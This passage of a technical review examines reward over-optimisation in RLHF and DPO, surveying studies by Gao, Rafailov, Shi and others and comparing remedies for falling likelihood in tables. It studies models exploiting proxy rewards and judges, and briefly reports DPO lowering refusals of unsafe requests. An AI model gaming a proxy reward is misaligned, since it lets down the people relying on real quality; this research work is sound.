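The constant *a* governs the early gains and *b* the later losses, and both come from fitting each method's curves separately. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25 in the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2 and returns to its starting level at *d* = 4. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so this peak would come at about 150 samples. The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

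Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the gold score declined later. They attribute most of the decline to answers that differ too much from those the proxy was trained on, which is close to the coverage explanation for DPO.

The smooth hump in gold score appears only in averages over many prompts, not in single prompts. For example, when the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

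Two further results affect how to read the DPO sweeps. First, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, because some changes to a model increase it without affecting quality, and small, well-aimed changes can affect quality a great deal. Second, adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on the training settings.

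The experiment measures the error between the proxy and the gold model. The gold model is itself only a stand-in for what people want, and the experiment does not measure any error in that approximation.

### The same hump without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the exercise for direct alignment algorithms in their scaling-laws paper. They fine-tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them on about 92,000 pairs of summaries. Three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), seven values of β and three model sizes gave 63 combinations. Each run made one pass through the data and produced four intermediate checkpoints and a final model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the resulting win rate replaced the gold score.

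With all three losses, the win rate rose, peaked and then fell as the KL divergence grew. A smaller experiment with the open model Gemma2-2b on Anthropic's dialogue pairs gave similar curves for DPO and SLiC, so the pattern isn't limited to summaries or to Pythia.

In the runs with small β, which let the model move furthest from the reference model, most models produced their best summaries after a quarter of the epoch. The rest of the epoch made the summaries worse on balance, while the KL divergence kept rising. With 128 pairs per update, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The checkpoints are too far apart to locate the peak exactly, and a single win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, but the decline recurs across losses and model sizes.

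IPO declined less than DPO or SLiC and ended at a lower KL divergence at the same β. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. These results are what we would expect from IPO's finite margin target. But a milder decline at a lower KL divergence doesn't show that IPO produces better text than the other losses at the same divergence. Comparing them at equal KL divergence wouldn't fully settle that either, because Gao and colleagues caution about comparing methods this way.

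Model size affected over-optimisation more than it had in RLHF. Under the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the 6.9B model and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the larger model was less prone to this. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the language model barely affected over-optimisation, whereas a larger reward model reduced it. The two findings are compatible because in DPO a single network is both the language model and the implicit reward model, so a smaller language model is also a smaller reward model.

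Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the DPO, IPO and SLiC win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in *d*, the square root of the divergence, fitted about equally well, and it has the same shape as the best-of-*n* formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as *d* increases, but they don't show which of the two formulas describes it, so the first formula's fit isn't good evidence that the mechanism is the same as in reinforcement learning.

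Length explains only part of the decline. Models trained with DPO tend to write longer answers because judges often prefer them, and a variant of the loss corrects for length. When Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8B model with this correction, the win rate still rose and then fell, and they thought the correction might make the decline worse. They also regressed the log-ratio between the trained and reference models on the length of the answers the trained model generated. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in runs constrained to stay close to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on simple features of the data such as length.

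### Accuracy on held-out pairs and the win rate

The decline does not appear to be over-fitting in the strict sense, which should also have made the models that wrote worse summaries worse at ordering pairs they hadn't trained on. Rafailov and colleagues found that, for DPO and SLiC, the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

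This result is evidence against interpreting the hump as over-fitting, but it isn't decisive, because accuracy on 256 prompts is noisy and noise in either measure weakens a correlation.

Rafailov and colleagues found no useful relation between the loss and the win rate either, but this comparison has a separate flaw when it includes runs with different β. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the loss depends on the margin, which is β times the raw gap between the two log-ratios. A raw gap of 100 at β = 0.01 and a raw gap of 10 at β = 0.1 both give a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313, although the first model has changed the relative odds of the two responses far more. Kruzhilov found pairs of runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference differed several-fold. Pooling losses from runs with different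 β could therefore have hidden some of the correlation between loss and win rate. Accuracy doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the sign of the raw gap, which multiplying by a positive β doesn't change.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model can fit the pairs and still write badly because of a problem from offline reinforcement learning. They interpret a model's logits as estimates of how well the text will turn out after each possible next token. Each estimate depends on a weighted average over everything that could follow that token, including tokens that appear in no training pair. When β is small, the highest estimates dominate this average. If the model overrates one unseen continuation, the error spreads back to the tokens that lead there, and the model becomes more likely to write them. This would explain why the decline is sharper when β is small, but they offer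 it as an interpretation and didn't test it separately.

### A moderate fall in likelihood goes with the best results

The sweeps so far concern distance from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the fall in log-probability of the preferred responses on held-out pairs, and the curve had the same shape. Win rates rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, then declined as their likelihood fell further.

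The hump rules out the simplest causal claim, that the fall in likelihood does more harm than training does good from the start. If that were true, the best model would be the one whose preferred responses had lost no likelihood. The hump counts equally against the view that the fall is entirely harmless, unless the later decline in quality has another cause that grows as likelihood falls. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and "are even necessary for improvement".

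The plot does not show that a fall in likelihood is "necessary" for improvement. Its horizontal axis is the square root of the average fall, so it cannot include a run in which the preferred responses became more likely. The models had also all been fine-tuned before DPO, and the forward-KL argument predicts that almost any change to such a model will lower the likelihood. Improvement and falling likelihood occurred together in this set-up, but a different one might produce either without the other.

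Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied likelihood more directly and used larger models. They trained the 7B and 35B versions of Command R, Cohere's instruction-tuned model from 2024, on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, with six settings for each. Unlike the loss in Rafailov's sweep, their hinge loss kept a term that favours a high likelihood for the preferred responses. They used a reward model to score the outputs on 433 prompts against those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models, and converted the difference in scores into a win probability.

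Neither a higher likelihood of the preferred responses nor a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses reliably brought a higher win probability. The best models were in the middle of the range on both measures. A quadratic curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with an error about 24% smaller for the 7B model and 26% smaller for the 35B model. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but these reductions are larger than one would expect from the extra parameter alone. For DPO and IPO on UltraFeedback, runs with very wide gaps got worse after about 1,000 updates, halfway through the single epoch.

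Answer length doesn't explain the pattern here. The correlation between the likelihood of preferred responses and the models' average answer length was −0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B model, and neither differed reliably from zero.

The best likelihood for preferred responses also seems to depend on the task. On two sets of factual questions, models that kept the preferred responses more likely scored higher. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer. For a question about where Dakar is, "Senegal" scored 100%, while a correct two-sentence answer that also named the region and the coast scored 8.7%. But the trend remained when GPT-4o judged the answers by content instead. On open-ended prompts, models that gave the preferred responses a lower likelihood used a wider range of words and phrases. Shi and colleagues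 argue that this variety helped the models handle unfamiliar requests until it became excessive.

Their evidence for the causal claim is limited. A reward model judged the outputs, so a model could win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The likelihoods are per-token averages, not changes from the reference model. Changing β or its counterpart also changes how far the model moves from the reference. Still, the results agree with Rafailov's sweep, which used different models, different data and a different judge, so the hump is hard to dismiss as an accident of one set-up.

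### Two warning signals

If a moderate fall in likelihood is fine and a large one is harmful, developers need to know when to stop training. Shi and colleagues propose tracking two measurements of the ten most likely tokens at each position.

The first is the entropy of those ten tokens, which is high when they share the probability evenly and low when one of them has most of it. In a simplified case with two tokens, the token from the preferred response starts with 90% of the probability, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. As that token loses probability, the entropy rises to its maximum of 1 bit at 50% each, then falls back to 0.47 bits when the token is down to 10%. Rising entropy therefore means that probability is spreading to other tokens, and a later fall suggests that one of them now has most of it.

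In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, entropy rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. This pattern fits the second and third links of the causal claim better than the likelihood curve alone does, because the turning point marks when something other than the preferred text becomes the model's most probable output. However, entropy doesn't identify that output, and a paraphrase of the preferred text could produce the same reversal.

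The second signal is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. A developer who watched only the entropy would miss this, because in some runs with the hinge loss the entropy kept rising while probability shifted to the thousands of less likely tokens. The output then became more random, and Shi and colleagues warn that a model in this state can start to mix languages.

Shi and colleagues suggest using the signals to stop training early, or to strengthen regularisation only when the entropy or the total probability drops. They call them strong predictors of decline, but a turning point that coincides with the peak gives little advance warning. The signals also behaved differently across datasets. On the private dataset, the total probability of the top ten tokens didn't fall for either model size. In some runs of the 7B model, the entropy later began to rise again along with the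 win probability, so stopping at the first reversal would have ended those runs too soon.

### Over-fitting on held-out pairs

None of the humps described so far requires over-fitting in the strict sense. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for it by measuring the loss on training pairs and on held-out pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on human judgements from the HelpSteer2 dataset. To make the data noisy, they reversed each label outside the test set with a probability of 20%. They averaged the results over eight runs.

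They compared ordinary DPO with their own method, LatentCP-DPO, which first fits a model to one part of the labelled data and uses another part to estimate how reliable the model's predictions are. For a new pair of responses, this gives a range of plausible differences in reward. The final stage trains on unlabelled pairs against the worst case in each pair's range. If the range allows either response to be better, the worst case penalises a large margin in either direction, so training keeps the margin small.

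| | After 4 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, loss on the noisy training labels | 0.328 | 0.114 |
| DPO, loss on held-out pairs | 0.682 | 0.734 |
| DPO, accuracy on held-out pairs | 57.1% | 54.1% |
| LatentCP-DPO, loss on held-out pairs | 0.679 | 0.679 |

DPO over-fitted, as its loss on the training labels fell by almost two thirds while its loss on held-out pairs rose. A model that assigned 50% to every comparison would have a loss of 0.693, so by this measure DPO went from slightly better than guessing to worse. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed above 50%, so the rise in loss came partly from large margins on pairs it ordered wrongly.

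The training loss shows that memorisation had begun even earlier. With 20% of the labels reversed at random, a model that predicted every true preference correctly but had not memorised the reversals could not get its average loss below about 0.50. DPO's loss was already 0.328 after four epochs. The final stage of LatentCP-DPO uses no labels, so there are no individual reversals to memorise, which may explain much of the method's stability.

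The experiment shows that DPO can over-fit in the strict sense, but it doesn't connect over-fitting with likelihood displacement. Liu and colleagues didn't report whether the preferred responses lost probability in these runs, and a model can memorise reversed labels whether or not they do. The comparison also doesn't measure the quality of the text the model generates. In a separate test on the open model Qwen3-8B, a reward model scored answers from models trained with the two methods almost identically, at 0.1238 for DPO and 0.1247 for LatentCP-DPO.

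Eight epochs is also far more than the single pass in the sweeps by Rafailov and Shi. In the first epoch, each batch contains only pairs not yet used in preference training, so the loss measured just before the model updates on a batch is a loss on new pairs. If that loss keeps falling through the first epoch while the summaries get worse, the model is still learning to order new pairs, and the decline in quality is over-optimisation.

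Even in the first epoch, the pairs in a batch are not entirely new if the dataset contains several pairs for the same prompt, or if developers have already fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses. A learning rate that is too high can also make held-out loss rise during the first epoch, without any repeated data. Only the run's held-out loss curve can show whether the model is over-fitting, so "over-fitting" is a poor name for a decline that starts after a quarter of an epoch unless that curve supports it.

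Gao and colleagues group over-fitting with over-optimisation, describing it as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The distinction still matters in practice, because more labels of the same kind should reduce over-fitting but might leave much of the over-optimisation. Repeating the data a few times did not harm their reward models. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

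### Why a sweep over β can't isolate the cause

The win rate forms a hump against the distance from the reference model and another against the fall in likelihood. It is tempting to ask which of the two fits better, but the two horizontal axes measure nearly the same thing. By the forward-KL argument, the average fall of the preferred responses after fine-tuning is roughly a KL divergence, taken in the opposite direction from the usual one. When a model has moved only a little, the two directions give almost the same number, since both are close to

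$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\log\tfrac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Divergence from the reference model and the fall in likelihood may not grow together after the model has moved far from it, but a smaller β or longer training still tends to increase both. Output quality would therefore rise and then fall when plotted against either one, even if only one of them caused the decline. Rafailov's two plots show the same runs with the same win rates, so the plot against likelihood is not independent evidence that the fall in likelihood matters.

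β doesn't even control distance in a simple way. The usual assumption is that a smaller β lets the model move further. Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model from 2025, with human judgements from HelpSteer3. At β = 0.002 the model ended at a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, and at β = 0.01 it ended at 0.54, as the assumption predicts. But at still smaller values it hardly moved at all.

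This happens because β has two roles in the loss. It sets how large the raw gap must be before the loss flattens out, and it multiplies the gradient. For a raw gap Δ, the margin is βΔ and the gradient with respect to Δ has size βσ(−βΔ). At the start of training Δ is zero and the size is β/2, so cutting β to a tenth also cuts the first update to a tenth. Kruzhilov measured the initial gradient over a twentyfold range of β and found it proportional to β to within about 2%.

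Suppose that training on a pair effectively ends once the gradient falls below some small tolerance τ. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives the gap at which the model stops:

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

If β is no larger than 2τ, the gradient is below the tolerance from the start and the model does not change. The final gap is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks for larger values. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006 for his runs, which puts the maximum near β = 0.0028. The formula gives a final gap of 91% of the maximum at β = 0.002, 59% at β = 0.01 and 11% at β = 0.1.

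These runs used plain gradient descent. Most developers use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the updates and hide much of the effect unless β is very small. Rafailov and colleagues used an optimiser of this type and plotted the measured KL divergence rather than β, so the result is no reason to discard their sweep. But it does mean that a comparison between two values of β may partly be a comparison between two learning rates. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that has the same optimum and lets developers set β and the learning rate separately.

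The restraint built into DPO may also weaken as the model moves away from its starting point. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) expands the loss around a margin of zero. One term rewards a larger margin, and another penalises its square. If the pairs came from the current model, the gradient of the squared term would match that of the KL penalty in RLHF. Offline pairs come from an earlier model, so the match holds only near the start of training. In a four-option example, the two gradients pointed in similar directions when β was large, but the similarity dropped quickly as β became small and could turn negative.

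Nguyen and colleagues also argue that, with offline data, the squared term pushes down the probability of both responses. They split its gradient into two parts, one of which has this effect, but the other part can offset it. If every response from the reference model had lost the same 5 units of log-probability, every raw gap would be zero and the two parts would cancel exactly. The safer conclusion is that the squared term does not resist a shared fall, as the scaling rule already implies.

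Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the two responses' current joint probability to their original joint probability, with an upper limit on this weight. They report that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when β is small. But the weight shrinks as a pair loses likelihood. In the worked example with falls of 10 and 40 units, the ratio would be $e^{-50}$, and the pair would have almost no further influence on training. The benefit could therefore come from better control of distance or from training less on pairs whose likelihood has fallen sharply.

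To separate the explanations, an experiment has to change the likelihood of the preferred responses while keeping the distance from the reference model about the same, or vice versa. A direct approach is to compare runs that are identical except for an added NLL term, measuring likelihood, KL divergence in both directions, held-out loss and output quality at every checkpoint.

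## Trials and production runs that keep the likelihood from falling

If the fall in likelihood causes the decline in quality, preventing the fall should prevent the decline. Researchers have proposed several methods for preventing the fall, and most do keep the preferred responses more likely. A trial tests the causal claim only if it also measures the quality of what the models write, preferably using the same trained models.

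### How the remedies change the loss

Two remedies strengthen the training signal that raises the preferred response's likelihood. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang et al., 2024) adds a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, weighted by α, to the DPO loss. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) proposes DPO-Positive (DPOP), which adds a penalty only while the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model.

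Three other methods weaken the downward push on the rejected response. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor *f*, usually a constant slightly below 1. Gate-DPO (Mouiche and Bahi) uses a factor *g* that shrinks as the rejected response becomes unlikely. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which replaces the rejected response's probability with a weighted average of its current and original values, $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}} = \lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

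The table shows these losses for the two outcomes in the worked example that have the same DPO loss. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses start at −50 and −52 and end at either −60 and −92 or −45 and −77, with β set to 0.1. Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Preferred response fell | Preferred response rose |
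|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\ell(r_w - r_l)$ | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| DPO with NLL term, α = 1 | $\ell(r_w - r_l) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ | 60.05 | 45.05 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | $\ell(r_w - r_l - \lambda\max(0,-r_w))$ | 2.127 | 0.049 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.95 | $\ell(r_w - f\,r_l)$ | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Gate-DPO, *g* = 0.08 | $\ell(r_w - g\,r_l)$ | 1.090 | 0.403 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | $\ell\big(r_w - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\big)$ | 1.263 | 0.448 |

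All five remedies give a lower loss when the preferred response's likelihood has risen, but the difference is tiny for DPO-Shift at this setting. Under DPOP, Gate-DPO and BDPO, the first outcome's loss is higher than the untrained model's 0.693, so training on this pair alone would not normally end at that outcome.

DPOP doesn't fully prevent the preferred response's likelihood from falling, because a larger fall in the rejected response's likelihood can offset the penalty. If the preferred response's log-probability stayed at −60 and the rejected one's fell from −92 to −142, the DPOP loss would return to 0.049. Cho and colleagues point out more generally that DPOP, like DPO, still reaches its lowest loss when the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever positive probability the preferred response has.

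BDPO closes this gap because, with λ at 0.5, $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}$ can never fall below half the rejected response's original probability. At β = 0.1, suppressing the rejected response can therefore add at most 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069, to the margin, and any further gain must come from the preferred response. Cho and colleagues prove that, with a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. With λ at 0.5, that probability could at worst halve, whereas DPO allowed it to fall by a factor of 22,000. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

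These changes also affect gradient entanglement, the overlap between the gradients of the two responses that lets a push on one move the other. If a remedy pushes the preferred response up with strength *a* and the rejected one down with strength *b*, one small step changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

$$a\,\|g_w\|^2 - b\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle,$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The preferred response falls only if the inner product exceeds *a*/*b* times $\|g_w\|^2$.

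The ratio *a*/*b* is 1 for DPO, 1 + λ for DPOP while its penalty applies, 1/*f* for DPO-Shift and 1/*g* for Gate-DPO. For BDPO with λ = 0.5, it starts at 2 and grows to about 150 once the rejected response's log-likelihood has fallen by 5. Adding an NLL term with α = 1 to DPO with β = 0.1 makes the ratio start at 21. It then keeps growing, because the push from DPO fades as the margin widens while the push from the NLL term doesn't. All five remedies make a fall less likely, though DPO-Shift at *f* = 0.95 only raises the threshold from 1 to 1.05. The rule covers a single pair, and training on other pairs can still lower the preferred response's likelihood.

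### The NLL term, DPOP and BDPO in one trial

Cho and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with DPOP, BDPO, and DPO plus the NLL term. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred responses. They tested the models trained on UltraFeedback with IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and those trained on the reasoning dataset UltraInteract with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

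They measured likelihood in a separate run that trained the 0.5B model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. The first two rows of the table come from that run, and the scores come from ordinary training.

| | DPO | DPO with NLL term | DPOP | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of preferred responses | Fell | Rose towards 100% | Rose | Rose |
| KL divergence from the reference | Large | Large | Small | Small |
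| IFEval, 0.5B model | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, 7B model | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B model | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

All three remedies raised the likelihood of the preferred responses, but they did not always improve the scores. The model with the NLL term scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO on GSM8K, as did DPOP on IFEval with the 7B model. BDPO had the highest score on every test.

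For the 0.5B model, distance from the reference model fits the scores a little better than likelihood does. The two methods that stayed close to the reference model, DPOP and BDPO, had the two highest scores on both tests. Adding the NLL term kept the likelihood from falling but didn't keep the model close to the reference, and the scores were nearer to those of ordinary DPO. This is the expected result if distance causes the damage. The 7B model doesn't fit the pattern, because DPOP came last there.

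None of these differences is large enough to be conclusive. Cho and colleagues ran each setting once, and with 541 instructions an IFEval score has a standard error of up to about 2 points. They also measured the likelihoods in a run that repeated a tiny dataset a hundred times, so the likelihoods and KL divergences in the ordinary runs may have been quite different.

That run also shows a drawback of the NLL term. The model came close to memorising the training responses because their probabilities were pushed towards 100%. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the constant weight α, which keeps the term pushing after the model has learned to order the pair. At the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the NLL term pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. They warn that this increases the risk of over-fitting, and that the weight is hard to choose. In their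 plots of the loss for a pair with initial probabilities of 40% and 10%, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, a weight of 1 worked well, and a weight of 10 moved the model far from the reference.

Any gain from an NLL term is also hard to interpret, because the term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If those responses come from a stronger model, the trained model can improve by imitating them, and it might have improved just as much if the likelihood had never been at risk of falling. Gains from BDPO are ambiguous in the same way, because once the log-likelihood of the rejected response has fallen by a few units, nearly all the remaining training signal raises the likelihood of the preferred one. A run that only continued fine-tuning on the preferred responses for the same number of steps would help to separate the effect of imitation from the effect of preventing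 a fall.

Unseen responses can also gain probability while the preferred response stays likely. Cho and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts with four possible responses each. DPOP kept the preferred response's probability from falling, but for one prompt it hardly rose above its starting value, and some unseen responses still gained probability. BDPO and the NLL term raised the probability of the preferred responses more effectively.

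### When better data works better than a fine-tuning term

Razin and colleagues found that DPO made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this drop in refusals more effectively than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss.

This counts against the simplest version of the causal claim, that the fall in likelihood itself does the damage. If that were true, the fine-tuning term should have worked better than filtering, because it acts directly on the likelihood of the preferred responses, which still fell a long way in the filtered runs.

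The similarity account may explain this result. A fine-tuning term raises the likelihood of the preferred refusal, but the loss still contains comparisons between two refusals, which have side effects on other responses. Filtering removes most of those comparisons. Razin and colleagues show, in an extension of their theory, that a fine-tuning term helps to counter displacement, so the result is evidence that filtering works better, not that the term has no effect.

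Changing the data worked better than adding a likelihood term in this comparison, but the reason is unclear because the filtered runs also involved far less training.

### DPO-Shift and the cost of protecting the likelihood

Yang and colleagues varied the strength of their remedy in small steps and measured both likelihood and quality. They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, both from 2024, for one epoch on UltraFeedback, after fine-tuning on a separate set of conversations. A smaller *f* reduces how strongly training lowers the likelihood of rejected responses, which should keep the preferred ones more likely. *Contrastive Preference Learning* used the same technique to choose between equally good solutions.

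The theory behind DPO-Shift predicts a trade-off between the preferred response's likelihood and the margin. After one training step, the gap in the preferred response's log-probability between DPO-Shift and DPO is (1 − *f*) times a weighted average of $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. When the two gradients overlap, a weaker push on the rejected response therefore leaves the preferred one more likely. But a weaker push also widens the margin more slowly. On the UltraFeedback test set, using the fine-tuned Llama model, the quantity that determines the effect on likelihood was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the quantity that determines the effect on the margin was negative for 81.7%.

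The experimental results were consistent with this. As *f* decreased, the preferred responses in the test set became more likely, and the model ordered a smaller share of test pairs correctly. Quality, scored from 1 to 10 on the conversation test MT-Bench, did not improve steadily with likelihood.

| Setting | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |
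| *f* = 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| *f* = 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| *f* = 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| *f* = 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| *f* = 0.6 | 6.169 | 6.331 |
| *f* = 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |

The most revealing comparison is between DPO and DPO-Shift at *f* = 0.95. Yang and colleagues report that the perplexity of the preferred test responses, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each token, was 18.996 under DPO and 4.475 under DPO-Shift. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 5% and 22%. Over a 200-token response, the log-likelihoods would differ by nearly 290 nats. DPO-Shift prevented much of the fall in likelihood, but at this setting it scored the same as DPO on one model and slightly lower on the other.

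This result is evidence against the idea that the fall in likelihood did much harm in these runs. If it had, so large a recovery should have improved the scores. However, MT-Bench may be too coarse to register the benefit. It has 80 questions, and the drop from 6.738 to 6.444 between neighbouring settings of the Llama model suggests that its results are noisy.

The noise also weakens the evidence for the best settings. Yang and colleagues tried 16 versions of DPO-Shift per model, so a few would probably beat DPO by chance. Seven versions beat DPO with Llama. With Qwen, three did, all of which changed *f* during training, and none of the ten constant values did. The best Qwen score, 7.044, came from raising *f* gradually from 0.95 to 1.

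The evidence is clearer at the other end of the range. With *f* at 0.5 or 0.6, the preferred responses were even more likely, yet both models scored well below DPO. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models over-fitting to the preferred answers and losing the ability to learn from the contrast with the rejected ones. Worse output went with a large fall in likelihood in the sweeps by Rafailov and Shi, but with too small a fall here. Together, these results support keeping the likelihood in a middle range more than they support a rule that it should never drop.

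Yang and colleagues also report that a quantised Llama 3.3-70B, used as a judge, preferred DPO-Shift's answers to DPO's when *f* was close to 1. However, they gave the judge the dataset's reference answer and instructed it to consider how close each answer came to it, as well as general quality. The closeness criterion favours a method designed to keep the reference answers likely. They also observed that DPO's answers were generally longer and less meaningful, which is more direct evidence of a difference in quality, but they report no measurement of this.

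Yang and colleagues also tried a run in the opposite direction, setting *f* to 1.05, and the Llama model soon produced unreadable text. A likely explanation is that this setting rewards lowering both likelihoods together. If both implicit rewards fall by the same amount *R*, a factor of 1.05 raises the margin inside the loss by 0.05*R*, so the loss improves even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. At β = 0.01, both log-likelihoods would have to fall by 6,000 log units to add 3 to the margin this way, so training could keep improving the loss by lowering them for a very long time.

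This run is the clearest sign in these trials that a fall in likelihood can ruin a model. However, its loss rewards the fall, while DPO's loss neither rewards nor penalises it. A model whose likelihood has fallen by thousands of log units has also moved far from the reference, so even this run can't separate the effect of the fall from the effect of the distance.

### Making the remedy depend on the rejected response

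DPO-Shift uses the same factor for every pair. Mouiche and Bahi argue that most downward pushes are useful and that only pushes on responses that are already very unlikely cause harm. Gate-DPO therefore computes a separate factor for each rejected response:

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where *s* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the response's tokens. At a mean of 15%, *g* is 0.92 and the loss is close to that of DPO. At 10% it is 0.5, and at 5% it is 0.08. The factor also has an indirect effect. A smaller *g* makes the margin in the loss smaller, so the weight on the pair fades more slowly and the preferred response keeps receiving an upward push. In the worked example, a *g* of 0.08 would make that push about 14 times as strong as under DPO.

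A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead of the mean, with a threshold of 0.005. Its factor never falls below 0.44, so it weakens the downward push by at most 56%. The two versions still raised the likelihood of the preferred responses by similar amounts, 1.17 and 1.30 log units with Pythia-410M on the Anthropic dialogue data. This suggests that moderately weakening the push in the right places can be enough to keep the likelihood from falling.

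The comparison included other remedies under the same conditions. DPO-Shift barely helped, as the likelihood of the preferred responses fell by 10.60 log units, compared with 11.90 for DPO. Additional fine-tuning before preference training didn't help, and the likelihood fell by 12.20. Cal-DPO, which adds a fixed target for each implicit reward, raised it by 1.03. At β = 0.1, the targets are a rise of 5 log units for the preferred response and a fall of 5 for the rejected one. Because Cal-DPO sets the level of each likelihood and not only the gap between them, its loss rises when both fall together.

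Gate-DPO raised the likelihood of the preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, but the size of the effect is less certain. For one model trained on dialogue data, Mouiche and Bahi's main comparison reports a fall in log-likelihood of 11.90 with ordinary DPO and a rise of 1.17 with Gate-DPO. In a separate test of the method's settings, with the same model, data and amount of training, they report a fall of 4.84 and a rise of 3.50. They do not explain the discrepancy. Gate-DPO did better than DPO both times, but differences of a few log units between methods may not be meaningful.

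In the 30-prompt quality test, the judges saw a reference answer and chose the response closer to it in meaning, which is a narrower criterion than overall quality. One prompt asked what the sea looks like from the beach. The DPO model called it flat and then repeated the word more than 50 times, while the Gate-DPO model described how to make a 3D model from a photograph. The judge chose the DPO answer. Mouiche and Bahi note that both kinds of model often repeated themselves in this way, and they attribute this to the small amount of training.

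As with LLaMA-7B, preventing a fall in likelihood can't explain why judges preferred the gated version of Cal-DPO for Pythia-410M, because Cal-DPO alone had already made the preferred responses more likely. If the judges' preference isn't noise, gating helps in some other way, perhaps by leaving unrelated responses closer to their original probabilities.

### SquaredPO resists decline without stopping the fall

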